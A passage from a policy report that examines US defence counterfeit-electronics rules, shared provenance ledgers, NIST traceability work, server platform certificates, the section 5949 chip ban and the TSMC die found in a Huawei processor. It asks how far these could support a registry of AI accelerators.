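The rules grew out of an investigation by the Senate Armed Services Committee, which published its findings in May 2012 as *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain*. The committee looked at the department's supply chain in 2009 and 2010 and found about 1,800 cases of suspect parts, involving more than a million parts in total. According to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012), the committee traced 70% of the suspect parts in 100 of the cases to China. It did not trace the other cases, so the share for all the suspect parts could be higher or lower.

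Reuters (2012) reports that some of the parts had reached the C-130J cargo plane, assemblies for special operations helicopters and the Navy's Poseidon surveillance plane. Nextgov's *More than a million fake parts suspected in defense supply system* (2012) adds the mission computers of a missile defence system. ChinaFile's *China Top Source Counterfeit US Military Electronics* reports that one company in Shenzhen had sold about 84,000 suspect components. The committee blamed the defence industry's reliance on unvetted independent distributors.

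Before the committee's final report came out, its chairman, Carl Levin, and its senior Republican, John McCain, used the preliminary findings to add new provisions to the defence act for fiscal 2012 (Stars and Stripes, *Flood of Chinese counterfeit parts put US aircraft at risk, report says*, 2012). President Obama signed the act in December 2011. Section 818, *Detection and Avoidance of Counterfeit Electronic Parts*, required the Secretary of Defense to assess the department's policies and to act on the results within 180 days.

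The contract rules took much longer. The department published its clause on detecting counterfeits in the Federal Register in May 2014 and its clause on permitted sources in August 2016. A government-wide reporting rule followed in November 2019, almost eight years after the law. Anyone creating a chip registry through procurement rules should probably plan for a similar wait.

### Twelve elements of a detection system

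Both of the department's clauses are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). The DFARS adds military rules to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rulebook for US government purchases. Contracting officers, who award and manage contracts, copy the clauses into contracts that involve electronic parts.

DFARS 252.246-7007, or the detection clause for short, has the title *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023). The contractor has to run a system with policies in at least these twelve areas:

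1. Training of staff
2. Inspection and testing, with criteria for accepting or rejecting parts
3. Processes to stop counterfeits from spreading
4. Tracking of parts from the original manufacturer until the government accepts the product
5. Use of permitted suppliers
6. Reporting and quarantine of counterfeit and suspect parts
7. Methods for identifying suspect parts and quickly settling whether they are counterfeit
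8. Design, operation and maintenance of the detection system itself
9. Passing the requirements on to subcontractors
10. Keeping up with counterfeiters' methods and with ways to detect them
11. Checking shared warnings about counterfeits before buying
12. Control of obsolete parts, so that authentic ones remain available for as long as possible

The contractor chooses its tests by weighing the probability of receiving a counterfeit, the probability that a test will catch it, and the harm it could do if installed. If 1% of the parts on offer are counterfeit and the tests catch 65% of those, about 0.35% of the parts tested will be undetected counterfeits. That rate might be acceptable for office telephones but not for missiles. The clause doesn't set an acceptable rate, so two contractors can both comply while doing very different amounts of testing.

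The quarantine rule is stricter. A contractor can't return a suspect part to the seller unless someone has established that it is authentic. Otherwise the seller could refund the money and offer the part to someone else.

The department evaluates these systems as part of its general reviews of contractors' purchasing. If it finds a system inadequate, the contracting officer can disapprove the contractor's whole purchasing system or withhold payments, which is a serious threat to a large defence company. But the reviewers evaluate policies and procedures and don't check the history of every chip.

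### One obsolete chip under the sourcing clause

DFARS 252.246-7008, *Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), ranks the places where a contractor may buy. Suppose that a contractor repairing radars needs 40 memory chips of a type that the manufacturer discontinued in 2009. Under this sourcing clause, it proceeds as follows:

1. It first tries the original manufacturer, the manufacturer's authorised suppliers, and suppliers that buy exclusively from these. An authorised supplier can be a distributor with old stock, or a company that still makes the chip with the original manufacturer's permission.
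2. If none of them makes or stocks the chip, the contractor may use an independent distributor that it has approved itself. It has to vet the distributor under industry standards and take responsibility for the chips' authenticity.
3. If its approved distributors have none either, it may buy elsewhere, for example from an unfamiliar broker on an internet platform. It then has to notify the contracting officer promptly in writing, arrange for inspection, testing and authentication, and show the government the results on request.

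The department originally called the distributors in the middle tier "trusted suppliers". The 2016 rule changed this to "contractor-approved suppliers", which makes it clearer that the government is relying on the contractor's judgement. The contractor can buy from these suppliers unless the department objects. According to a later Federal Register notice, the department generally checks the contractor's choice of suppliers during its purchasing reviews, so an objection may come long after the contractor has installed the chips.

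Suppose the contractor finds its 40 chips at an approved distributor. It needs a way to trace them back to the manufacturer, which in practice usually means a file of invoices, packing slips and certificates. The distributor's papers might show that it bought the chips in 2018 from a liquidator, which got them from a bankrupt factory. If the factory's papers survive and name an authorised supplier, the chain is complete and the contractor keeps the file. If those papers are missing, the contractor must have the chips inspected, tested and authenticated, and keep the test records instead.

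A gap in the records doesn't by itself oblige the contractor to notify the contracting officer. That duty applies to third-tier purchases, and also when a subcontractor other than the manufacturer refuses to accept the clause, or when the contractor can't confirm that the chips are unused and that no supplier has mixed them with used or returned ones. A contractor whose records are missing several years will often be unable to confirm this, and will then have to notify the officer.

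The notice might not identify the chips precisely. If the 40 chips are for a batch of circuit boards under one contract, the contractor can send one notice for the whole batch and list the serial numbers of the boards.

If the laboratory finds credible evidence that the chips are not authentic, they become "suspect counterfeit" parts. A contractor with a detection system must then quarantine them and report them to the contracting officer and a shared database, the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP).

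### Who is bound and who pays

The detection clause directly binds only contractors subject to the Cost Accounting Standards, a set of bookkeeping rules for companies with large government contracts. Under DFARS's *Contract clauses* (2026), contracting officers must leave it out of contracts set aside for small businesses. The sourcing clause has no such exception, and contracting officers also use it when they buy commercial products, such as ordinary servers.

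Both clauses extend down the supply chain through flow-down, in which each company copies the terms into its contracts with its own suppliers. When a contractor passes on the detection clause, it leaves out the opening sentence, which exempts companies not subject to the Cost Accounting Standards. A small firm that sells chips to a large contractor may therefore need a detection system that it wouldn't need if it sold the same chips directly to the department.

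Contractors must include the sourcing clause in their subcontracts, except those with the original manufacturer. For example, a server maker that buys accelerators from NVIDIA to fill a military order doesn't have to put the clause in its contract with NVIDIA.

Removing a counterfeit part from finished equipment can cost far more than buying a genuine replacement. Suppose the 40 memory chips cost $50 each, so a new set costs $2,000. If workers have already installed one in each of 40 radars, and opening, repairing and retesting each radar costs $5,000 in labour, the total cost rises to $202,000.

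Section 818 shifted this cost to contractors. Under many defence contracts the government reimburses a contractor's allowable costs, but the law made the cost of counterfeits and the resulting repairs unallowable. Congress soon softened the rule in a section of the fiscal 2013 act, which Wifcon's *Contractor Responsibilities in Regulations Relating to Detection and Avoidance* reproduces. After a further amendment in fiscal 2016, a contractor can recover the cost if it has an approved detection system, got the part from the government or a permitted source, and gave the government timely notice.

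A contractor that orders chips from government stock must still follow the sourcing clause, but it can charge the government for any tests. If the chips turn out to be counterfeit or suspect, the government replaces them for free and considers changing the delivery schedule.

### Reports to GIDEP

The Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP) lets government agencies and companies in the United States and Canada warn each other about faulty and counterfeit parts. A report on a suspect chip normally gives the part number, the manufacturer named on the label, the lot or date code, the supplier, and the reasons for suspicion. Only registered members can read these reports. If one contractor finds counterfeits with the date code 0812, others can check their own stock for that code.

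The detection clause requires such reports from the contractors it binds. The FAR also has a reporting clause, 52.246-26, which can apply to other agencies' purchases as well. The Department of Energy's *Part 46* (2025), a copy of the revised FAR text, gives a 60-day limit for reporting. For the Defense Department, the FAR clause covers larger purchases of electronic parts and of products that contain them. It does not apply when an agency uses the simplified procedures for commercial products, which an agency would probably use to buy a standard AI server.

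Companies have reasons not to report counterfeit parts, since a report reveals that they bought fakes and may anger a supplier. The FAR clause partly addresses this by protecting defence contractors from civil liability for reporting counterfeit electronics, as long as they made a reasonable effort to check the facts.

Before reporting became compulsory, most cases of suspect counterfeits never reached the GIDEP database. The Senate committee found that GIDEP had received only 217 reports in 2009 and 2010, mostly from six companies. Even if each report covered a different one of the committee's 1,800 cases, 88% of the cases were missing from the database.

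GAO reviewed the issue again in 2016, after the Department of Defense had required its agencies and contractors to report counterfeit parts. GAO counted 526 reports for fiscal years 2011 to 2015, most of them from contractors. It also found that the department wasn't checking whether its agencies reported as required, and that agencies had restricted some reports to government readers, so contractors couldn't use them to avoid the same counterfeits.

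### What the counts can show

ERAI, a private company, runs a similar database for the electronics trade. Its reports and GIDEP's are useful for learning which parts counterfeiters are copying and which suppliers to avoid, but much less useful for estimating how common counterfeits are. McCain raised one problem when he asked how many counterfeit parts the supply chain had missed if it had caught a million (quoted in ABC News, *Senate Homes in on China's Role in Counterfeit Parts*, 2011).

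The number of reported counterfeits depends on four things:

reported counterfeits = parts bought × share counterfeit × share detected × share reported

A database supplies only the number of reports. If the counterfeit share halves while companies become twice as likely to report, that number stays the same. Agencies and contractors told GAO that attention from Congress had increased reporting in 2011 and 2012, and that better buying practices partly explained the later decline. Both explanations are plausible, but the count can't show how much each contributed.

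The number of cases also depends on how investigators collect them. The Senate committee's total works out at 900 cases a year, and GAO's at about 105 reports a year. The committee searched companies' records for cases, whereas GIDEP contains only what its members submit, so the 88% difference isn't evidence that counterfeiting fell. If parts are counted instead of cases, one busy supplier can noticeably change the total. The Shenzhen company's 84,000 components, for example, are equal to about 8% of the committee's million.

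It is therefore hard to say how well the defence rules work. They give contractors good reasons to buy from authorised sources, and some report changing their buying habits. But there is no reliable estimate of the share of military chips that were counterfeit before or after the rules. Counts of counterfeit reports are even less informative for AI accelerators, since smuggling a genuine accelerator gives nobody a reason to file a report.

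### The overhaul of procurement rules

The Trump administration has been rewriting the government's purchasing rules since 2025 through the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul. Both defence clauses remain in place so far. DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, an interim order that took effect on 1 February 2026, keeps their numbers and January 2023 dates and makes only trivial edits, such as "flowdown" for "flow down". The FAR's reporting clause has also kept its number.

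The permanent rules could still differ from the interim ones. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* describes a two-phase process in which interim orders are followed by formal rulemaking and public comment. The FAR has already reached the formal phase, but the proposed rules of June 2026, listed by SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), did not include Part 46, which covers quality assurance and governs counterfeit reporting. The White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026) announced two more packages to cover the rest of the FAR.

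*FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that officials are considering new numbers beginning with 52.4 for all FAR clauses. This would change the reporting clause's number, but would not automatically change those of the two defence clauses, which begin with 252. A separate proposal under section 5949 of the fiscal 2023 defence act would restrict government purchases of certain chips from 23 December 2027, according to DLA Piper (2026).

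### Why the files don't add up to a registry

Suppose the Defense Department buys 125 servers with eight accelerators each, and the server maker bought all 1,000 accelerators directly from NVIDIA. Since NVIDIA is the original manufacturer, the server maker has used a top-tier source and doesn't have to test the accelerators or notify anyone. The sourcing clause requires a contractor to trace parts only if it is neither their manufacturer nor an authorised supplier. A server maker with NVIDIA's permission to sell the accelerators would probably count as an authorised supplier, so the clause might not require it to keep tracing records.

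This makes sense as a defence against counterfeits, because a chip that comes straight from its maker is unlikely to be fake. But a registry needs an entry for every chip, and most AI accelerators initially come straight from their maker.

Contractors that keep tracing files usually identify chips in them by part number and by lot or date code. The clause does not require a separate number for each chip. If a contractor buys 40 chips from a lot of 5,000, such a file can't be used later to distinguish those 40 from the rest of the lot.

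The files also stay with the contractors. The government can ask to see them, but nobody combines them into one list, so an official looking for every buyer of a particular lot would have to ask each contractor. Some records would be missing, because contractors normally have to keep them for only about three years after the final payment.

The clauses require tracing only until the government accepts the product. Neither clause requires anyone to update the tracing records if the military later moves a server to another base, replaces one of its modules or scraps it.

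The department tracks some of its equipment after delivery under other rules. The DoD order of February 2026 also contains a warranty clause, under which the contractor supplies a globally unique identifier for each serialised item. According to PRIA, a service that summarises federal regulations, the department tracks these warranties in its registry of uniquely identified items until they expire. This registry is much closer to an AI chip registry than the counterfeit clauses are, because it has an entry for each item and stays in use after the sale. But it covers equipment that the department owns and wants to keep track of, whereas an AI chip registry would depend on reports from owners who may prefer to hide a transfer.

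Flow-down is probably the feature most worth borrowing, because a registry would also have to reach companies that never deal with the government. It works for the Defense Department because the department is the final buyer, and a supplier that rejects its terms may lose the sale. A registry's terms would have to pass in the opposite direction, from NVIDIA to its customer and then to each later buyer. NVIDIA could make its customers promise to report every resale and to demand the same promise from whoever buys next. But by the third sale, NVIDIA has already been paid, and the new owner has little to lose by breaking the promise unless it still needs NVIDIA for repairs or software.

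## Shared provenance records across companies

A shared provenance record would connect the records that different companies keep about a chip, so that a data centre operator could trace an accelerator back to the foundry without asking every earlier owner for its files. For an AI chip registry, the newest entry would be the most useful, because it should name the current holder.

### How a signed chain works

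A signed chain uses the same kind of key pair as attestation, but each company holds a private key, instead of each chip, and signs its records with it. Suppose that a chip maker sells an accelerator to a distributor, which then sells it to a data centre:

1. The maker writes a record with the accelerator's ID and date of manufacture, and signs it.
2. When it sells the accelerator, the maker signs a transfer record that names the distributor. This record includes a hash, or fingerprint, of the first one.
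3. The distributor compares the accelerator's ID with the records and signs a confirmation that it has arrived.
4. The distributor and the data centre do the same for their own sale. Each new record includes a hash of the one before it.
5. The data centre reads the accelerator's ID, checks every signature and recalculates every hash.

If the distributor changes the date of manufacture, the maker's signature on the first record is no longer valid, and the hash in the transfer record no longer matches. The distributor can't fix either without the maker's private key.

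Ujjwal Guin of Auburn University, a co-author of the counterfeit surveys described earlier, has worked on several systems for tracing chips by their electronic chip IDs (ECIDs) or similar identifiers. *End-to-End Traceability of ICs in Component Supply Chain for Fighting Against Recycling* (Zhang and Guin, 2020) addresses used chips sold as new. A record of each chip's transfers makes these chips easy to spot, because it already shows a sale to an end user.

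Later designs from Guin's group require the buyer to confirm each transfer. Zhong, Ebrahim and colleagues (2023), in *A Modular Blockchain Framework for Enabling Supply Chain Provenance*, criticise an earlier proposal that left transfers entirely to the owner, because mistakes, failed deliveries, thefts in transit and dishonest members can all make such a record wrong. Dixon, Cui and Guin, in *Blockchain-based Framework for Securing Integrated Circuits in the Supply Chain*, require two steps for the same reason, so that a seller alone can't transfer a chip to a new owner by accident or on purpose.

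### An honest sale and a double sale

Suppose a distributor in Singapore sells an accelerator to a data centre in Malaysia. Both use a shared ledger, a single list of transfers that all members can check. The distributor enters the transfer, and the ledger's software checks that the distributor is the current holder and marks the transfer as pending. When the accelerator arrives, the data centre reads its ID and confirms the transfer, and the ledger then lists the data centre as the holder. If the box is empty or contains a different chip, the data centre doesn't confirm, and the distributor remains responsible for the accelerator.

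Suppose the distributor has copied the accelerator's ID onto a cheaper board and tries to sell that board to a firm in Germany. The distributor enters a second transfer, but the software rejects it because the ledger no longer lists the distributor as the holder of that ID. If the German firm pays only after the ledger shows a transfer, it loses nothing.

Signatures alone would not have stopped the second sale, because the distributor could have signed one transfer to Malaysia and another to Germany, each with a hash of the same genuine earlier record. Both chains would pass every check, and neither buyer would know about the other. To catch the double sale, somebody has to keep all the transfers in one list, or at least compare the separate lists.

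Even a shared ledger can't show which of the two boards is genuine. If the distributor enters the sale of the cheap board first, the German firm becomes the registered holder. The data centre in Malaysia then has the real accelerator but can't register it. Investigators can see from the conflict that something is wrong, but they have to examine both boards to find out what.

### Ledgers that several companies keep

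The usual proposal for a shared ledger is a blockchain, a list that several computers store in identical copies. Each new block of entries contains a hash of the previous block, and the computers follow a common procedure to agree on the order of the blocks. Most designs for chips admit only approved companies, which makes them much cheaper to run than a blockchain anyone can join, such as Bitcoin's.

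SEMI, the trade association behind the E142 and T23 standards, sells T25, a blockchain specification for sharing provenance records across companies. In its statement of purpose, SEMI argues that neither a chip maker nor a maker of finished products can achieve traceability alone, and that distributors and materials suppliers have to cooperate too. There appear to be no public reports of chip makers using T25 in production.

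Zhong and colleagues' own design has separate ledgers for chip designs, fabrication, finished chips and complete systems, and each company can use only the functions that suit its role. Detailed files, such as test reports, stay on the companies' own servers, and the ledgers hold only hashes of them. A competitor therefore can't read a report from the ledger, but an auditor with access to the file can check that nobody has altered it.

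The design treats chip designers (such as NVIDIA), foundries (such as TSMC), system makers and end users as trusted. This assumption is reasonable for counterfeits, which often enter through distributors and brokers, but poor for smuggling, where people at the seller and the buyer may be working together, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro-linked case. Both sides could have signed, so a ledger that required both signatures would have accepted the sales.

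Confidentiality is also harder to achieve than some proposals suggest. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) recommends storing a hash of each chip's ID instead of the ID itself. A hash can't be run backwards, but someone who knows the ID's format can calculate the hash of every possible ID and look for a match. With six-character lot codes, 25 wafers per lot and 63 dies per wafer, there are

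36⁶ × 25 × 63 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹²

possible IDs. A good graphics card can calculate about ten billion hashes a second, so it could try them all in about six minutes. A competitor could then count a chip maker's lots from the public hashes. The remedy is to add a long random number to each ID before hashing it and to give that number only to the chip's holders.

*ICtoken* (2024) extends the idea from chips to whole machines. It gives each chip a token that tracks it from fabrication to the end user, identifies a circuit board by the set of chips on it, and identifies a finished device by a hash that covers its boards. Replacing an accelerator would therefore change a server's identity. At the repair rate assumed earlier, about half of all eight-module servers would need a new identity within three years. This would inconvenience their owners, but it would let an inspector quickly notice an unrecorded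 repair.

A government running a national registry wouldn't need a blockchain for this. It could keep the list in an ordinary database and refuse double sales in the same way. Identical copies make more sense for an international registry, because each country might suspect the others of editing the list.

### NIST's linked records

In the July 2025 draft of the NIST framework by Pease and colleagues, groups of companies run their own databases with whatever technology they prefer, rather than sharing a single ledger. Each record gives the type of event, the company and facility, the ID of the item, and links to earlier records. Each link contains what a computer needs to find the earlier record, plus a hash to check that nobody has changed it.

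Every record also has two times, one for the event and one for its entry into the database. The draft requires both for ordinary bookkeeping, but they would also help an investigator find entries worth questioning, such as a March sale that a company entered in August, just before an inspection.

For a data centre that has just received a server, a trace might run as follows:

1. The data centre's record of receipt links to the server maker's shipping record.
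2. The shipping record links to the record of the server's assembly.
3. The assembly record links to the server maker's receipts for the eight accelerators.
4. Each receipt links to NVIDIA's shipping record for that accelerator, and from there to the record of its manufacture.

These links all point to earlier records, which suits a buyer. A registry has to trace forwards, from a list of chips to their current holders, but the manufacturing record contains no links to later events. An authority could search every database for an accelerator's ID only if every group of companies gave it access. Pease and colleagues also warn that tracing forwards raises privacy risks, because the IDs could reveal sensitive information about the people or companies using the products.

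The links wouldn't prevent a double sale either. Two shipping records in different databases could both point to the same accelerator, and each buyer's trace would succeed. The databases' operators would have to compare entries to notice the duplicate.

The draft stops when a product goes into use and leaves maintenance for future research, so a registry would need additional records for repairs and scrapping. The draft also describes a shipping record as linking to the product's manufacture or assembly, which fits a factory better than a distributor that only buys and resells.

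### The chip industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, made three main criticisms of the draft in October 2025.

The first issue was complexity, since making a chip can require 300 different inputs and the chip may cross seven borders on the way. The association complained that the draft left out companies that design chips but don't make them, contract manufacturers, and distributors. This gap is serious for AI accelerators because NVIDIA designs chips but doesn't make them, and many of its products reach users through other firms.

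The association also objected to the cost of collecting and storing so much data. For a registry of AI chips, storage would be cheap. If each accelerator produced ten records of two kilobytes, a million accelerators would need 20 gigabytes. Keeping the same records for each of the 106 dies in a package would take about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Connecting different companies' software would cost far more than storage, but still little compared with the price of the accelerators.

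Confidentiality is the strongest objection. Chip companies regard their supplier lists as trade secrets, and their customers may also be their competitors. The association gave the example of a customer that learns who designed a chip and hires away the engineers to make its own version. It also warned that someone could use bulk queries to work out a company's sales, suppliers and customers.

To limit these risks, the association wanted a voluntary system that would store links to data, not the data itself, and restrict who could search it and how often. Those search restrictions conflict with a registry's purpose, since an authority would need a bulk query to count the accelerators in Malaysia, for example. A possible compromise is to let the authority search the whole list while each company sees only the history of the chips it is buying.

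NIST does not appear to have published a direct reply. The final version, from September 2026, moves partly towards the association's position. In the abstract, Pease and colleagues stress that the framework needs no central repository and that companies can choose what to disclose, and they present it as a conceptual approach with a set of principles. But NIST had already spread the records over several databases in the draft and promised companies control over sensitive information, so it is hard to say how much the objections influenced the final version.

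The industry has had clearer success in resisting reporting requirements for connected vehicles. The association points out that the US Commerce Department proposed making companies report the hardware inside these vehicles, then accepted a declaration of conformity instead. A registry proposal that required complete parts lists would probably meet the same resistance, though one that required only an ID and a holder for each chip might meet less.

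### Signed component lists for servers

Platform certificates cover a much smaller part of the problem, but companies already sell them. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, defines a platform certificate as a signed description of a computer, which can list each component's maker, model and serial number. The certificate also refers to the computer's trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip with its own secret key, so nobody can simply present the certificate with a different machine.

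The server maker creates the certificate at the factory. When the server arrives, the buyer runs a program that checks the maker's signature, challenges the TPM to prove that it holds its key, and compares the components it finds with those listed in the certificate. If someone replaced a storage drive on the way, the serial numbers won't match. After a legitimate repair, the maker or service company can sign an additional certificate that records the change.

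NIST tested this approach in a laboratory with Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and others. Its guide to the project, Special Publication 1800-34, came out in December 2022 and covers laptops and servers. Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise sell servers with such certificates, so buyers can use the certificates before the rest of the industry adopts them.

A platform certificate could catch a swapped accelerator if the server maker lists accelerators in it. However, the checking program often has to rely on the serial number a component reports, and a fake component can report a copied number. The certificate also describes the server as it left the factory and doesn't name its owner, so it stays valid if the server is resold to another country.

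The three designs compare as follows:

| Design | What it records | Where the records are | Double sale | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain, as in SEMI T25 and the Auburn designs | Chips and their transfers | Ledger with copies at several members | The ledger can refuse it | Published specification and academic proposals |
| NIST linked records | Manufacture, assembly, shipping, receipt and first use | Databases of different industry groups | Visible only if someone compares databases | Final framework, with test software for a laboratory |
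| Platform certificates | Components of one computer | With the computer or its maker | Not covered | On sale with some servers |

The software for the NIST framework is at an early stage. NIST said in *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework* that the code was still under review and would become public after approval. The project page by Pease and colleagues describes the software as a minimal version for studying data sharing in a controlled laboratory. Signed certificates for individual chips are technically further along, but Semiconductor Engineering calls their implementation "spotty, at best", because governments, chip makers and packaging houses differ in how much they want to invest.

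### What section 5949 requires suppliers to know

A new US law could push companies to ask more about the chips they buy. Section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain certain Chinese chips. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) lists the companies named so far: SMIC, a foundry; CXMT, which makes working memory; and YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage. According to *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*, the ban also covers their subsidiaries and affiliates, and the government can add other companies with ties to a country of concern.

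The ban takes effect on 23 December 2027. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes federal purchasing rules, proposed the detailed rule on 17 February 2026 and took comments until 20 April. It does not appear to have issued a final version, so the details below could change.

The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) would require a company to make a "reasonable inquiry" before it offers electronics to the government. A server maker could check its NVIDIA accelerators easily, because NVIDIA names its foundries and memory suppliers. But it would also have to find out about the power controllers, network chips, storage drives and other parts, which come from dozens of suppliers. Labels may not help, because a chip that SMIC made for another company normally carries the other company's brand.

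The server maker can search the websites of its suppliers and the chipmakers, or use commercial supply chain tools. If that isn't enough, it has to ask its suppliers, which may have to ask theirs. It then certifies that it has made the inquiry and isn't offering any banned chips. If it finds any, it must disclose them with its offer so that the government can consider an exception or a waiver.

A contractor that discovers or suspects a banned chip during the contract must also report it within 72 hours, although the law would have allowed up to 60 days. To encourage reports, the law protects a company from civil liability for disclosing banned chips in products that someone else made. A company that reports banned chips in its own products gets the same protection only if it makes a documented effort to find and remove them.

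For critical systems, the ban also covers equipment that uses another product containing a banned chip. The FAR Council gives the example of a drone's ground station, which could contain no banned chips and still be unacceptable because the drone it controls contains one.

Under the proposal, agencies don't have to remove equipment they already own, and commercial products with no alternative source are exempt until 23 December 2028. Agency heads can also grant renewable waivers of up to two years. The FAR Council estimates that the proposal would cost companies and the government $530 million in the first year and about $1.9 billion over ten years.

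This is a large effort, but it would add little directly to a registry. A supplier has to know which company made each type of chip in its product, but it doesn't need to identify individual chips or know who owns them after the sale. If a server model contains no chips from the three companies, one inquiry can cover 10,000 servers of that model. The supplier needs finer records only when the same part comes from two sources, for example if a designer orders one power controller from both SMIC and another foundry. It then has to know which foundry made each lot.

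The law may still help indirectly, because suppliers will need contracts and software for passing on information about where chips come from. The Commerce Department is also considering a website listing organisations that have certified their products as free of banned chips. Unless they had reason to doubt the list, contractors could rely on it instead of asking the same supplier repeatedly. A registry could use the same channels to report serial numbers and transfers, though companies would have to agree to share much more sensitive data.

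### Where the chain breaks

A signature proves who made a statement but not that the statement is true. A dishonest employee at a foundry could make 1,000 dies and register only 950. Checking those 950 would not reveal the other 50, so an auditor would have to compare the ledger with wafer test and genealogy records. A recycler could also register a used accelerator as new. Dixon and colleagues try to prevent this with a rule against registering chips from outside brokers, but the rule can't stop a member from lying about its own products.

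Refusing outside chips creates a different problem when a chip passes through a non-member. If a member sells an accelerator to a broker outside the system, the ledger can't record the sale, so it still lists the seller. If a member later buys the accelerator from another broker, that member can't register it without special permission. Military contractors that buy obsolete chips from brokers would often have this problem.

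If each buyer has a 90% chance of taking part in the shared record, a chip that changes hands five times has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of having a complete history. The missing buyers won't be a random sample, because smugglers have the most reason to stay out. A registry could hold the last registered owner responsible for a chip until a new owner confirms the transfer. Sellers would then have good reason to insist on confirmation, and brokers that refused to give it would find it harder to buy chips.

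A valid record can also end up attached to the wrong object. Pease and colleagues connect each record to an item through a unique identifier, which they call a cyber-physical link. If that identifier is a serial number on a sticker, someone can loosen the sticker with a hair dryer and move it to another item. In the Supermicro-linked case, the alleged dummies would have matched their records even if every record had a valid signature. An ECID is harder to move than a sticker, but a dishonest owner can still copy it.

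Attestation could strengthen the link for accelerators that support it. The ledger would accept a buyer's confirmation only with a fresh signature from the chip. A dishonest buyer could still forward the signature request to an accelerator somewhere else. The main drawback is that somebody has to install and switch on the accelerator at every transfer. A data centre will do that anyway, but a distributor normally leaves servers in their boxes. A practical rule might therefore let distributors confirm by serial number and require a signature from the chip within, say, 30 days of its arrival at a data centre.

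## Tracing recovered chips back to their buyers

Two investigations give an idea of how far existing records help in tracing a chip found in the wrong place to its buyer. One began with a die inside a Huawei AI processor, and the other with the wreckage of missiles and drones in Ukraine.

### A TSMC die in a Huawei processor

TSMC says that it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US sanctions, according to Li, in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*. Four years later, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, then seen as the most advanced AI chip available from a Chinese company, and found a die that TSMC had made. Press reports give this sequence:

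1. TechInsights told TSMC about the die before publishing its findings.
2. TSMC notified the US Commerce Department, a couple of weeks before The Japan Times (2024) reported the discovery on 23 October.
3. TSMC matched the die to a design from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and suspended shipments to that company, according to PhoneArena.
4. Sophgo denied having any direct business with Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that it carried out an internal investigation and sent TSMC a report to support its denial.
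5. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added 16 companies in China and Singapore, including Sophgo, to its Entity List, a blacklist that restricts what they can buy. On the same day it announced a new rule for foundries (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025)).

The reports differ on what alerted TSMC. Li writes that the company went to the authorities after it received a suspicious order for a chip resembling Huawei's processor, whereas a source quoted by The Japan Times says the warning from TechInsights alerted it. Both could be true if the warning led TSMC to recheck its orders. But if TSMC needed the warning, its own checks had failed to catch a very large customer.

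Notebookcheck reports that Huawei used a shell company to obtain enough TSMC dies for nearly three million Ascend chips, and that a teardown of a later processor, the Ascend 910C, also found TSMC silicon. TechInsights (2025) confirmed that it had analysed a 910C but released the results only to subscribers. The three million estimate is rough, and it may count dies instead of finished processors, each of which contains two compute dies in the case of the 910C. Even so, it implies a very large order. If the dies were as large as an H100's and all of them worked, three million would fill about 48,000 wafers, or 1,900 full lots.

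TSMC must therefore have had plenty of records about these dies. A foundry can identify a customer from a die's circuit pattern alone, because it makes a separate set of masks (the templates for the pattern) for each design. The press reports don't say whether anyone also read an electronic chip ID (ECID). An ECID would have led to the die's production date, which could have shown whether the dies in the 910C left TSMC before or after it stopped supplying Sophgo.

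TSMC's records named the company that placed the order, perhaps accurately. But TSMC could not determine from the pattern or an ECID who received the dies after Sophgo. The next records in the chain belonged to Sophgo, which had a strong reason to deny a sale to Huawei.

### The January 2025 rule on foundry checks

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that foundries couldn't rely on what customers told them about their chips, and explained why in its new rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But a customer could order a die just below that transistor count and have a packaging house build it into a more powerful product. Some contracts also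 barred foundries from analysing their customers' design files, and it can be hard to judge a chip's performance from a design file anyway.

The new rule starts from something that a foundry always knows, which is the manufacturing process it used. BIS presumes that any logic chip from a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one is a restricted data centre chip. A foundry or packaging house then needs a licence to export it to any country, unless one of these conditions applies:

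- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorised". To be authorised, it has to be based in Taiwan or certain other countries, have no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and let the foundry report on its orders.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the embargoed countries, and attests that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
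- A packaging house on BIS's approved list gives the same attestation.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The foundry calculates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies. On a process that fits 100 million per square millimetre, a 200 mm² die counts as 20 billion transistors, and two in one package count as 40 billion. A customer therefore can't get around the limit by splitting a large processor into two dies.

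The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo orders if TSMC had followed it. As a Chinese company, Sophgo couldn't have been an approved or authorised designer. TSMC would therefore have needed a licence unless it, or an approved packaging house, had packaged the dies and attested to a low transistor count. Bare dies bound for Huawei's packaging line would have had no such attestation.

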